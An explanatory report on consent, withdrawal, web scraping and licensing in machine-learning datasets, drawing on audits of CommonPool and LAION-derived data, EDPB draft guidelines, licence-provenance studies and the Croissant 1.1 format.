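Even if everyone pictured in a dataset signs a consent form, they can agree only to what someone has described to them, and the dataset may stay in use for decades. A form that mentions "developing novel algorithms" permits many uses while giving little information about them. This problem is well known in medical research.

One option is tiered consent, in which participants decide separately about each kind of use or disclosure. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* describes a Korean project that recorded 32 people during debates. The researchers asked participants to consent to the study and, separately, to the release of footage containing their faces and voices. Twenty-one agreed to the release, and the researchers left the other 11 out of the published footage. With a single form, those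 11 would have had to accept the release or stay out of the study.

*Collection of 2429 constrained headshots of 277 volunteers for deep learning* describes a similar approach for another dataset. All 277 volunteers consented online, and the 12 whose faces appear in the article gave separate written consent to be shown there. Asking again is reasonable because having one's face printed in an article is different from being one of hundreds of people in a downloadable dataset.

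Tiered consent works only for choices that the creators can list in advance. For the rest, Andrews and colleagues suggest dynamic consent, in which participants stay in touch through an online service and can approve new uses one at a time or choose to approve everything. Alternatively, a board of representative participants could decide on everyone's behalf. Both need money and staff for as long as the dataset exists, and participants can become hard to reach when they move house or change their email addresses. Andrews and colleagues accept that managing consent could be a considerable burden for small research groups, and propose that these groups pool their resources.

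Creators can also restrict how a dataset may be used. Sony's terms for its image dataset FHIBE forbid using it to train models, except to detect or reduce bias, and forbid using it for law enforcement or emotion recognition. These limits make the original consent much more specific, but they also make the dataset less useful. They depend on users following the terms, since Sony does not track what users do with the images.

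None of these replies helps people outside the dataset. Andrews and colleagues mention research on distinguishing Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces, for which the researchers had obtained informed consent. Critics objected because the technology could help the Chinese authorities watch Uyghurs, nearly all of whom had no say in the study. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, two scholars of information ethics, argued more generally in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) that when enough people volunteer their data, others can draw conclusions about those who refused, so a minority's consent affects everyone. This problem belongs under the datasheet's question on impact analysis, but that question is too narrow because it mentions only the impact on data subjects.

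### Agreement in name only

Barocas and Nissenbaum also doubt that notice can inform people even about foreseeable uses. A notice that explains everything is too long and technical for most people to read, while a short, plain one leaves out details that might have changed their minds. People therefore agree without knowing what they have agreed to, and a clearer form can't fully solve the problem. They see this as a reason to put less weight on consent and more on what anyone may fairly do with the data, whatever people have signed.

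Partnership on AI approaches the same difficulty through "consentability", the legal scholar Nancy Kim's term for whether valid consent to an activity is possible at all. That question should come before any review of the consent form. The organization wants documentation to address whether people had a real alternative, could refuse without penalty, and could reasonably understand the later uses of their data.

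Sony took more care over this than most. It told vendors not to pay participants for recruiting others and not to help anyone sign up, in case participants felt rushed past the consent form. Because all the materials were in English, participants also had to pass an English test by answering two of three multiple-choice questions correctly, with two attempts allowed. The published example gives three possible meanings for the word "significant". If all the questions have three options, someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 45% chance over both. Passing without guessing shows only that a participant knows some English words, not that they understood a paragraph about biometric data. A few questions about the consent form would have been better evidence of that, and a datasheet could report the results.

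Consent has value even when the form is imperfect. Participants in both the Sony and Imperial projects knew that the dataset existed, who was making it and how to complain. Andrews and colleagues compare this with FFHQ, a dataset of faces collected from the web without consent, and call its opt-out option "hollow", because someone who doesn't know they are in a dataset has no reason to ask to leave it.

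### Withdrawal after release

Participants who do know may still withdraw too late for the creator to delete every copy of their data. Partnership on AI notes that a creator who keeps the only copy and has users log in to access it can delete a person's data in one place. Once users have downloaded the files, the creator can only ask them to delete their copies. Xiang and colleagues observe that even retracted datasets continue to circulate in derived versions.

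Sony uses a form of consent management that records who has agreed to what and who has received the data. Users of FHIBE must register with a name, an organisation and an email address, and agree to delete old versions and not pass the images on. The system should reach honest users, but Sony cannot check whether anyone has deleted a file. Sony must also hold more personal data, because without participants' names and email addresses it would struggle to match a request to the right photographs.

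A stricter approach is to avoid distributing copies. The Research Data Alliance's *Guidance on Informed Consent in AIDV* (2024) discusses data visitation, in which researchers analyze data where it is held, with restrictions on removing it. A withdrawal could then take effect for all future users at once. However, the method has no settled definition, and it suits hospital records better than a benchmark that thousands of people want to run on their own machines.

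Deleting a photograph doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and retraining without the photograph can be very expensive. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* considers machine unlearning techniques, which aim to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, but cautions that nobody has yet validated them for medical AI governance. Until someone does, it recommends that consent forms at least guarantee to exclude the person's data from future training and openly describe the remaining risk.

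FHIBE's participants accepted a limit of this kind when they signed. Withdrawing does not affect publications or technology already derived from their data. The ban on most training makes the limit less serious for them, since testing a model on a photograph does not change the model. The Imperial participants agreed to let researchers train models on images of their heads, so their right to removal "at any time" is most useful before anyone has used the images.

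## Consent answers for data scraped from the web

Unlike a team that recruits volunteers, the creators of a dataset that software gathered from public web pages have no consent form to describe, and they usually don't know who is in the data. The accurate answer to the datasheet's question about consent is "no". That is awkward to publish, so creators tend to add other facts, such as that the images were already public or that their software obeyed instructions from websites.

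### Two datasheets for data about people nobody asked

The two datasets compared here both derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages. As Hong, Hutson and colleagues recount in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the German non-profit LAION used that archive to compile LAION-5B, a 2022 list of about 5 billion captioned images. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other well-known image generators on it. LAION took the list down in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

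In *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024), Samson, Barazani and colleagues picked images from Re-LAION-5B to test whether AI models recognise private content and to train them to do it better. They wanted pictures that anyone would call private, such as passports, debit cards, fingerprints, nudity and private chats. Their three small datasets contain 320 different private images in all.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, went back to Common Crawl itself and built CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion images with captions. Researchers compete to find the subset of it that trains the best model. Both teams worked through the questions of Gebru and colleagues:

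| Question | Privacy datasets from Re-LAION-5B | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People "were not directly notified" | "Individuals were not notified about the data collection" |
| Consent | "The individuals did not provide personal consent"; the images were already public | The software respects robots.txt; some uploads may have lacked consent; filters and face blurring reduce the risk |
| Withdrawal | "Yes", through LAION's request page | LAION's request page, plus help in finding where the image is hosted |
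| Ethics review | None by an institutional board | No formal review |
| Impact analysis | No formal analysis | Fairness tests on trained models, and another team's study of an earlier LAION dataset |

Samson and colleagues give the clearer answer on consent because they state the fact first and then defend it. Their defence is weak where they answer the question about notice by citing Re-LAION-5B's Apache 2.0 licence. Neither that licence nor a photographer's licence is a substitute for consent.

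Gadre and colleagues answer the question about consent by saying that they respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells automated programs which parts of the site they may visit. They don't answer yes or no, so a reader has to infer from their answer about notice that nobody consented.

The answers on withdrawal are odd in both datasheets, because the question applies only "If consent was obtained" and neither team obtained any. Both teams describe an opt-out instead. For the privacy datasets, people opt out of LAION's list, and Samson and colleagues don't explain how a removal there would reach their own copy of the image addresses.

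For scraped data, a more useful answer to the consent question would be "no", followed by which refusals the software honoured, who had made them, and the date it checked for them.

### What CommonPool's creators disclosed

Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion candidate images in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of them and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Software then discarded about 19% as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and removed near-copies of images used in standard tests. They drew 12.8 billion at random from what remained.

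CommonPool was published as a table of image addresses, captions and technical details, without the images. Users who want the images run a script that downloads them from the original websites, so each of these users scrapes the web again.

The datasheet is franker about sensitive data than most people would expect. Gadre and colleagues wrote that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They warned that someone might identify people despite the blurring, because the face detector could fail and captions probably contained names. They also acknowledged that some material might be confidential and online only through malice or ignorance. This is much more informative than the entry on the card for the scanned tobacco documents, "More Information Needed". But the datasheet gives no quantities and hardly any examples, so users can't judge the size of the risk.

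The main protection was face blurring, which the answers on people and consent mention repeatedly and describe as automatic. Hong and colleagues point out that a user can turn it off with a setting in the download script. The table also records the location of each detected face so that the script can blur it, and anyone can use the same coordinates to extract the faces.

Gadre and colleagues called CommonPool a "research artifact for academic exploration" and wrote that building widely used products on it would be "incredibly irresponsible". But they released the table under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. The licence covers only the table because the images belong to other people. By the time of the audit, Hugging Face had counted more than 2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller versions. Some people posting on the project's GitHub page mentioned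 downloading it for a company, but it is unclear whether this was for research or for a product.

### What only an audit could show

Jamie Morgenstern, who co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets", was also on the team that audited CommonPool. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues used the download script's default settings to get the smallest official version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of the whole. They used software to read text in the images and flag possible personal details. Because the software raised many false alarms, they checked the flagged images by eye before counting them.

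Their keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 still loaded. Removing anything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that matched a LinkedIn profile or similar page on at least three details, such as a middle name, employer and university.

Since the sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in the whole. A random count of this size typically varies by about its square root, here 13. Hong and colleagues allowed a margin of roughly two and a half times that, because they were making several estimates at once:

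168 ± 32 = 136 to 200, or 136,000 to 200,000 in all of CommonPool

The published figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of this range. It is also conservative because it excludes the other 637 résumés that looked genuine but that the team couldn't match to a person.

To check for faces, the team ran Amazon's commercial face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images, alongside the free detector that Gadre and colleagues had used. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 images where the free detector found none. The team looked at all 1,445 and found a real human face in 854, a drawing in 357, and no face in 234. Each sampled image represents 128,000 in CommonPool, so the free detector missed real faces in an estimated 109 million images, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

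This count includes only images in which the blurring missed every face, so it omits group photographs in which the detector caught some people and missed others. But most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20, and few strangers could recognise anyone at that size. The 52 images that also contained a name are more worrying. They are equivalent to more than 6 million across CommonPool, although the name may not always belong to the person shown.

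A careful reader could have estimated the scale of the blurring problem without an audit. Gadre and colleagues tested their face detector and found that it caught 90.5% of faces, which they described in the datasheet as "strong performance". The detector flags a face in about a quarter of CommonPool's images, or some 3 billion. If it misses nearly one face in ten, it must miss hundreds of millions of faces. The datasheet does not include this estimate.

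In the data, Hong and colleagues found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, and birth certificates, some of them children's. Some résumés gave the applicant's disability, race or children's birth dates. Around 102,000 image files in the sample also contained location tags, and 28.6% of the 5,000 that the team examined gave exact coordinates. The script saves these tags by default.

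The datasheet says "we respect robots.txt files", which was true when Common Crawl archived the pages but, at least by 2025, not when the images were downloaded. The download tool fetches the images separately, often from a different server. In their audit, Hong and colleagues found that this tool ignored robots.txt and obeyed only a tag that operators can attach to individual images. A website that had banned scraping through robots.txt would also have had to tag every image to keep its images from being downloaded.

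### Who is able to refuse

Robots.txt is one of several ways to refuse scraping, and most of them are open only to people who run websites or own copyrights.

| Means of refusal | Who can use it | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Website operator | Visits by automated programs to all or part of a site |
| Tag on an image | Operator of the server that stores it | Automated use of that image |
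| Terms of service | Company that runs the site | Scraping, or particular uses |
| Copyright notice or watermark | Photographer or publisher | Copying without permission |
| Takedown request | Anyone who learns that they are in the dataset | Staying on the list |

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, November 2025) reports how often such refusals occur in CommonPool. The study used two random subsets of the dataset, of 12.8 million and 128 million entries, and kept only entries with English captions. In the larger subset, 1.22 million images, or 2.55% of those that still loaded, had some form of copyright notice. That suggests about 122 million such images in the full dataset. Nearly nine in ten of the notices found were in the file's metadata, where someone looking at the picture would not see them.

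Watermarks were more common. Lee and colleagues inspected 955 images and found watermarks on 106, or 11%. Software is bad at detecting watermarks, so even a dataset creator who wanted to honour them would struggle to do so. LAION had published a watermark score for each image in LAION-5B, but at the usual threshold only about a third of the flagged images had a watermark, and the score missed about half of the watermarked images.

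Two members of the team read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from ones that prohibit scraping. The 50 domains supplied only 45% of the English images, so roughly 27% of the English images are known to come from domains that prohibit scraping. The rules of thousands of smaller sites remain unknown.

Even the 60% figure is less reliable than it seems, because many of the domains only store files for other websites, as Amazon's servers do, and their terms may differ from those of the site where the picture appeared. CommonPool records the address of the image but not of the page, so nobody can look up that site's terms. Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish the page address too, which would take little effort.

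The robots.txt files show that website operators have become selective about which programs they allow. Among images from sites whose files named GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect training data, 93% came from sites that banned it entirely. Those images make up about a quarter of all the images from the top 50 domains. Far fewer operators ban every program, since that would also remove their sites from search engines. CommonPool's script is not identified as an AI company's crawler, so it can get past a ban on GPTBot. Many files also banned Common Crawl, which obeys such bans, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the operators added them after their pages were already in the archive. The table still directs users to those sites.

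Lee and colleagues use "data owner" to mean whoever put the image on a web page, so their figures don't measure what the people in the pictures wanted. Hong and colleagues describe an image from a news article about a high-school student at a queer event. The student had given the photograph to the news site for that article. The student has no say if the site's operator later welcomes crawlers, and an operator who bans them may be doing so to protect the site's income. A ban can still protect the people pictured, but they haven't necessarily agreed to crawling if there is no ban.

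Takedown requests are the only entry in the table meant for data subjects, and they work only for people who know where to find their data. For a while LAION-5B had a public search tool that could help with this, but it could equally help someone find another person's details. One person found photographs from their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. A member of the LAION team replied that removal was up to the website, because LAION's curators "are not hosting any of these images". CommonPool's creators promise to help more, by responding to requests and telling people where the image is.

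Even then, a request can fail because other websites hold copies of the data. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a Social Security number to a social media account in the same name. CommonPool's copy came from another website, so deleting the original post would not have kept the document out of the dataset.

### The case for scraping without consent

Defenders of scraping usually point out first that the material is already public. Samson and colleagues write that they release no new sensitive data. CommonPool's creators host no photographs, only a table of links. When a website deletes an image, its link stops working, which reduces the harm a dataset can do. About a fifth of the links in the audited sample had failed within roughly two years.

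But gathering scattered material makes it easier to find. Someone searching the web for passports would have to sift through many pages, whereas Samson and colleagues have sorted their passport images into a labelled category. They evidently see the danger, because they release the list only to people who fill in a request form and promise to delete the images after use. The argument also assumes that the person in the image made it public, which isn't true of a patient whose hospital photographs leaked.

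The law gives the argument limited support. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, but for material that people posted themselves, a business needs a reasonable basis for believing that they meant it for the general public. Hong and colleagues argue that a program collecting billions of images indiscriminately can't have such a basis. Their argument is persuasive for identity documents and leaked files, but less so for news photographs, because both states also exempt widely distributed media. Hong and colleagues accept that this exemption could cover part of CommonPool.

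University ethics boards have been more accepting. LAION's team concluded that it needed no ethics review because the data was public and the team did not "intervene with the people depicted", and Gadre and colleagues repeated this reasoning in their datasheet. Hong and colleagues' ethics board decided that their audit was not research on human subjects, even though it involved looking people up on LinkedIn.

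CommonPool is valuable for research. A model trained on its best subset correctly classified 79.2% of images in a standard test, while OpenAI's equivalent, trained with the same amount of computing, classified 75.5%. OpenAI had never released its training data. Outsiders could audit CommonPool only because it was public, and a rule that led developers to keep such datasets private would leave people much less informed without protecting them any better.

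Still, research value doesn't justify including every image. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring faces made little difference to their models' performance. Models trained on their best subset, 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion images, did better than models trained on the full pool. They chose that subset for quality, not privacy, and they needed a large pool to compare selection methods. But their results make it hard to argue that good models need images of recognisable strangers or résumés.

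Getting consent for a dataset as large as CommonPool would also be impractical. Sony spent about $74 per released photograph, and at that rate a consented CommonPool would cost over $900 billion. Most of the people in it would be impossible to trace.

The same excuse doesn't work for 320 images, which would cost less than $24,000 at Sony's rate. Samson and colleagues found that about 100 training images were enough to improve a model greatly, so a dataset made with volunteers and mock documents might have been enough. An earlier project, Biv-Priv, tried this with 26 participants. Samson and colleagues criticise it for reusing the same props and for including blank sheets and black screens among its "private" images, but more money and care could fix those faults. Convincing fakes would probably have done just as well as real documents, since Samson and colleagues admit that they can't always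 tell whether the passports and debit cards in their own dataset are genuine.

### Legitimate interest and the 2026 draft guidelines

In Europe, the main legal defence of scraping is legitimate interest. This GDPR ground allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it has a lawful interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

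The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out how this applies to scraping in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. In mid-November it still listed only version 1.0. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, does not expect a final version before the end of the year.

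The draft covers only private organisations, so it doesn't directly address university researchers like many of those behind CommonPool. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the board has drafted separate guidelines for scientific research. But the scraping draft also covers organisations that reuse a dataset someone else scraped. A company that trained an image generator on CommonPool would have to justify its own use, whatever the dataset's creators wrote in the datasheet.

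A company that relies on legitimate interest would not need to show consent. Reed Smith reads the draft as treating consent as generally unworkable for scraping at scale, and Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* identifies legitimate interest as the most likely legal basis. A dataset can therefore be lawful even if its datasheet answers "no" to the consent question. The argument is then about whether the company needed the data and what it did to protect people.

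To show need, the company would have to explain why a narrower collection wouldn't be enough. Gadre and colleagues' own results on blurred faces and smaller subsets would make that difficult. The draft also recommends filters for data such as identity numbers, and Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's creators did not use software to remove such data.

Under the draft, a website's refusal to allow scraping helps protect data subjects when interests are weighed. Reed Smith explains that if a site blocks scrapers and states that nobody may use its members' data for AI, those members can't reasonably expect anyone to scrape it. Running CommonPool's script without checking robots.txt would count against the company. But the draft also states that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent, according to *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* by the software vendor Secure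 Privacy.

The difficulty of contacting people can excuse a company from writing to each person, but IAPP's *Thought for the week* notes that the company must still publish a notice on its website. Reed Smith adds that the notice should list the scraped sources as completely as possible, ideally with dates, and that good practice includes letting people opt out before collection begins. CommonPool documents its sources well, since its table gives the address of every image, but it handles opting out badly because people could object only after they were already in the table.

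Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) objects that the draft doesn't always adjust its demands, even though it concedes that a scraper may not know what it has collected and that a model can't easily unlearn it. The objection has some force. "Highly likely" was an honest description of what Gadre and colleagues knew about 12.8 billion images, and no team could have looked at them all. But Hong and colleagues needed only a thousandth of the dataset to find the résumés and 100,000 images to measure the failures of the blurring. A team able to download 16.8 billion images could have run the same checks before release.

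## Questions about permitted use, licences and restrictions

The datasheet has no single question about whether a company may build a product on a dataset. The answer depends on the creator's recommendations, the licence, other people's rights in the contents, and what the data subjects and the law permit. Gebru and colleagues spread these matters over four of their seven groups of questions. Croissant has a required field for the licence and a separate, optional one for other conditions of use.

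### Who can object to a use

Creators describe suitable and unsuitable tasks in their answers to the questions on uses, but these answers are only advice. A creator who writes "not for medical diagnosis" can't stop a hospital from using the dataset for diagnosis unless the licence or a contract also bans it. CommonPool's creators, for example, warn about using it in products, but its licence doesn't prohibit that use.

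Under distribution, datasheets ask about both licences and terms of use in a single question. A licence is enforced through copyright or, in the EU, a special right in databases, so someone who copies a dataset outside the licence's terms may infringe those rights without ever having read it. Terms of use are a contract and normally bind only the people who accepted them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) discusses OpenAI's terms, which forbid customers to use text produced by its models to develop competing models. A customer who publishes that text as a dataset might be in breach of contract, but OpenAI would have a harder case against a stranger who downloads it.

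A contract can also cover matters that copyright doesn't. To get the chest X-rays described in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), researchers sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify the patients.

Creators can license only the rights they hold, so the datasheet has separate questions about restrictions from third parties and from outside sources. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) gives the example of Dolma, a large collection of text. Its contents aren't openly licensed, though many people think they are because the collection itself has an open licence.

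Limits set by data subjects' consent belong under collection, and other legal limits, such as export controls, under distribution.

| Limit | Group in the datasheet | Who can object | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended and discouraged uses | Uses | Nobody, unless the licence or a contract repeats them | Nobody |
| Licence | Distribution | Holder of the rights in the dataset | Anyone who copies it |
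| Terms of use or signed agreement | Distribution | The other party to the contract | Those who accepted it |
| Rights in the contents | Distribution, composition | Authors, photographers, publishers | Anyone who copies the contents |
| Consent | Collection | Data subjects, data protection authorities | Anyone who handles the personal data |
| Export controls and similar rules | Distribution | Public authorities | Whoever the rule covers |

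When the binding limits conflict, the strictest one applies, because permission from one party can't cancel another's refusal. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The licence gave users no protection, since the books' authors had never agreed to it. As Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Trust the Label*, a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

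Sometimes a user doesn't need permission. American law excuses some copying as fair use, and EU law has exceptions for data mining. A US court held that Anthropic's training on pirated books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping the pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. Mahari and colleagues expect fair use to be a weaker defence for datasets created specifically to train models, because training is the use their creators meant to license.

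### A merged medical dataset

Suppose a hospital releases 6,000 chest X-rays under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use. The patients consented to research on lung disease. A university releases another 4,000 X-rays under CC BY, which requires credit but allows commercial use. A third team merges the two sets, marks every broken rib, and publishes all 10,000 images under CC BY. A company then downloads them to build a fracture detector.

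| Restriction | What it still covers | Can the company see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the source and note changes | All 10,000 images | Only if the team kept the names |
| No commercial use | The hospital's 6,000 images | No |
| Research on lung disease only | The hospital's 6,000 images | No |
| Terms for the new fracture labels | The labels | Yes |

The ban on commercial use still applies, even though the merged set's label doesn't show it. Under Creative Commons terms, everyone who receives the hospital's images gets permission directly from the hospital, on the original conditions, and the merging team can't widen that permission by changing the label. The hospital could therefore object to the company's product even though the company relied on the label in good faith. The company can use the university's 4,000 images, but only if the merged set records where each image came from.

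The limit to lung disease is even easier to lose because the licence never mentioned it. The merging team's work was non-commercial, but the team exceeded this limit by marking fractures. If the patients are still identifiable, data protection law applies to both the team and the company. If they aren't, the promise binds mainly the hospital that made it.

The team could have avoided most of this by keeping the images in two folders, each with its original licence, and releasing only the fracture labels under CC BY. They could then have stated the limit on consent in the datasheet.

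Some combinations of data cannot lawfully be released under any single licence. *A large annotated medical image dataset* (2019) describes a collection of scans under CC BY-SA, a "share-alike" licence. Anyone who publishes an adapted version must use the same licence, which allows commercial use. If the university had chosen CC BY-SA, no single licence for an adapted version of the combined data could have satisfied both the university and the hospital. If the hospital had required a signed promise not to share the images, the team could not have published them at all.

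A project may combine datasets that have different licences. *Probing Intrinsic Medical Task Relationships* (2026) uses 39 datasets, with licences ranging from public domain to non-commercial. One dataset's licence is listed as "Unknown" and another's as "multiple licenses".

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, measured how often medical datasets reuse each other's images. They gathered 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets, shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells, and recorded whether each cell was above or below the median brightness. This gave each scan a 4,096-bit code, and they treated two scans as copies if their codes differed in at most 100 bits. Using this method, along with adjustments for particular datasets and tracing by hand, they found 118,487 duplicate pairs. When 782 datasets from one archive are counted as one, 136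 of the resulting 253 datasets shared scans with at least one other.

The true number is higher because the software misses duplicates. Kirchhoff and colleagues inspected 1,000 pairs that it had flagged and found that 989 were duplicates, but they also found 974 duplicates among 4,000 pairs that it had not flagged. A correct match shows that two scans are the same, but not which dataset had the scan first, so it can't restore a lost licence. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore propose a short machine-readable record in which the makers of a merged dataset list each source, what they took from it, how they changed it and what licence it had.

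### The 2023 audit of text datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project by Mahari and colleagues, was the first to measure lost licences on a large scale. It audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to particular tasks.

For each dataset, researchers collected every licence mentioned in the research paper, in the collection's documentation and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, an index of research papers and datasets. They then searched for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, because the licence in a code repository may cover only the software. They recorded whether that licence allowed commercial use and whether it required credit or share-alike. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

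GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no licence for about 70% of the datasets (72%, 69% and 70% respectively). Tracing the datasets back to their creators reduced the share with no known licence to 31%. Most of the missing licences therefore existed but had been lost between the creator and the website.

Mahari and colleagues also report that the websites' entries were too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of the datasets, respectively. Those percentages mix two problems, because they count a blank entry as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. A blank at least warns a careful user to look further. A restricted dataset with a commercial label is more dangerous, and the audit's counts make it possible to separate the two. Of the 432 datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use, the websites showed:

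| Website | A restriction | No licence | Commercial use allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0 | 374 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 93 | 217 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 169 | 256 | 7 |

Hugging Face had the most dangerous errors, with 28% of the restricted datasets labelled as allowing commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's. Some of the 122 are disputable, however, because the audit treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence even for people who had never accepted them.

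### Measurements since 2023

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and added the terms of the websites and AI models that the data came from. Only a quarter of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence. But measured by quantity, 99.8% of the text had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources, as did 78% of the speech and 99% of the video. This is a strict test, and for text the restricted source was often an AI model whose terms forbid competing products.

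The dataset's licence was inconsistent with its sources' terms for 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video. Part of this is due to YouTube, which supplied about 70% of the speech and video. Uploaders can give their videos an open licence, but YouTube's terms still forbid outsiders to collect videos with software. A dataset creator who checked only the uploader's licence would miss this restriction.

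Missing licences remain common on hosting sites. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which 74.7% of all datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. The 2023 audit covered only popular datasets, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

Even when a dataset's licence label is correct, the documents that should come with it may be missing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets with one of three permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as copies include the licence text and copyright notice. Only 2.3% of the datasets included both documents. The researchers warn that reuse without them may fall outside the licence. That seems too strict for someone who downloads the data from its creator, because the creator could hardly object to a user relying on the creator's own label. The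 omission matters more when others pass the data on, because they can't reproduce a notice they never received.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues followed licences from datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them, and then to applications on GitHub. Of 232,270 such chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. In the rest, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, share-alike terms 4.7%, and every other kind of licence with stronger conditions less than 7%. One dataset's licence forbids commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept these restrictions.

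The 95.1% is poor evidence that application developers respect permissive licences. Most of them choose a permissive licence for their own software, so it often matches the dataset's licence by coincidence. The figures would probably be much the same if developers never looked at the dataset's licence.

Jewitt and colleagues call the loss of conditions "license laundering", but it is not always a breach. A model's developer has to keep a share-alike licence only if the model counts as an adaptation of the dataset, and the law on that is unsettled. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch training corpus whose builders assumed that a model might be an adaptation, so they left out all material under non-commercial licences. The merged X-rays are a simpler case, because the new dataset contains copies of the hospital's images.

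### How Croissant 1.1 encodes permissions

Version 1.1 of Croissant, released in early 2026, lets creators state conditions of use in a form that software can read. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) combines two existing standards to do this.

The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a list of codes for the kinds of research a dataset allows. It grew out of 19 "Consent Codes" for genetic data that researchers proposed in 2016, according to *Getting your DUCs in a row*. Some DUO codes name a permitted type of research, and others add limits to it. OBO Foundry's *Data Use Ontology* explains that many restrictions on human data, such as "only available for cancer use", come from the participants' original consent.

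The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) supplies the grammar. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines it as a language for statements about how people may use content. In Croissant, ODRL can attach conditions to a DUO code. A creator could write "general research use, non-commercial only" like this:

```json
"usageInfo": {
  "@type": ["CreativeWork", "odrl:Offer"],
  "name": "General research use, non-commercial only",
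  "odrl:permission": {
    "odrl:action": { "@id": "duo:0000042" },
    "odrl:constraint": {
      "odrl:leftOperand": { "@id": "odrl:purpose" },
      "odrl:operator": { "@id": "odrl:eq" },
      "odrl:rightOperand": { "@id": "duo:0000046" }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| usageInfo | Holds the conditions for the dataset, or for part of it |
| @type | Marks the entry as an ODRL offer, a set of terms open to users |
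| name | A description for human readers |
| odrl:permission | Introduces something that users may do |
| odrl:action | The permitted activity: code 0000042 is general research use |
| odrl:constraint | Introduces a condition on the permission |
| odrl:leftOperand | What to check, here the purpose of the use |
| odrl:operator | How to compare it: "eq" means "equals" |
| odrl:rightOperand | The required value: code 0000046 is non-commercial use |

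MLCommons's own example of the same policy contains three slips. First, the accompanying text describes general research use, but the code in the example, 0000006, covers only health, medical and biomedical research. Second, the condition is named "Non-commercial use only", but its code, 0000018, also requires the user to be a non-profit organisation. EGA's *Data Use Ontology*, a table from a European genome archive, lists 0000046 for non-commercial use alone. Third, the condition has no left operand. Steidl (2016) noted in a message to the group developing ODRL that a condition must have a left operand, an operator and a right operand.

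A person reading the example would understand what MLCommons meant, but a program that followed the codes would refuse access to a linguist and to a company doing non-commercial medical research. If the program skipped the incomplete condition instead, it would give access to a company developing a commercial drug. The specification's editors made these mistakes despite knowing the format better than almost anyone, so ordinary dataset creators will probably make them too.

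### Whether software can enforce a restriction

When MLCommons announced version 1.1, it promised "automated enforcement of consent and licensing" and called the format "an active enforcer of data governance". The Open Data Institute, which helped write it, says AI agents will be able to check automatically whether a use is legally and ethically permitted.

Software can compare a code in a file with the purpose a user declares, but it can't check whether the declaration is honest or whether the creator entered the right code. In the example of the merged X-rays, the third team would probably have entered CC BY and left the optional usageInfo field empty. The company's software would then have found no restriction and approved the product.

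Croissant partly solves this by letting a creator record that a dataset derives from an earlier one. Software could then follow that link to the hospital's file and find the original conditions, but only if the team adds the link and the hospital has described its data properly. The team could also attach separate conditions to the hospital's images in the merged file, which would let the company pick out the 4,000 it may use.

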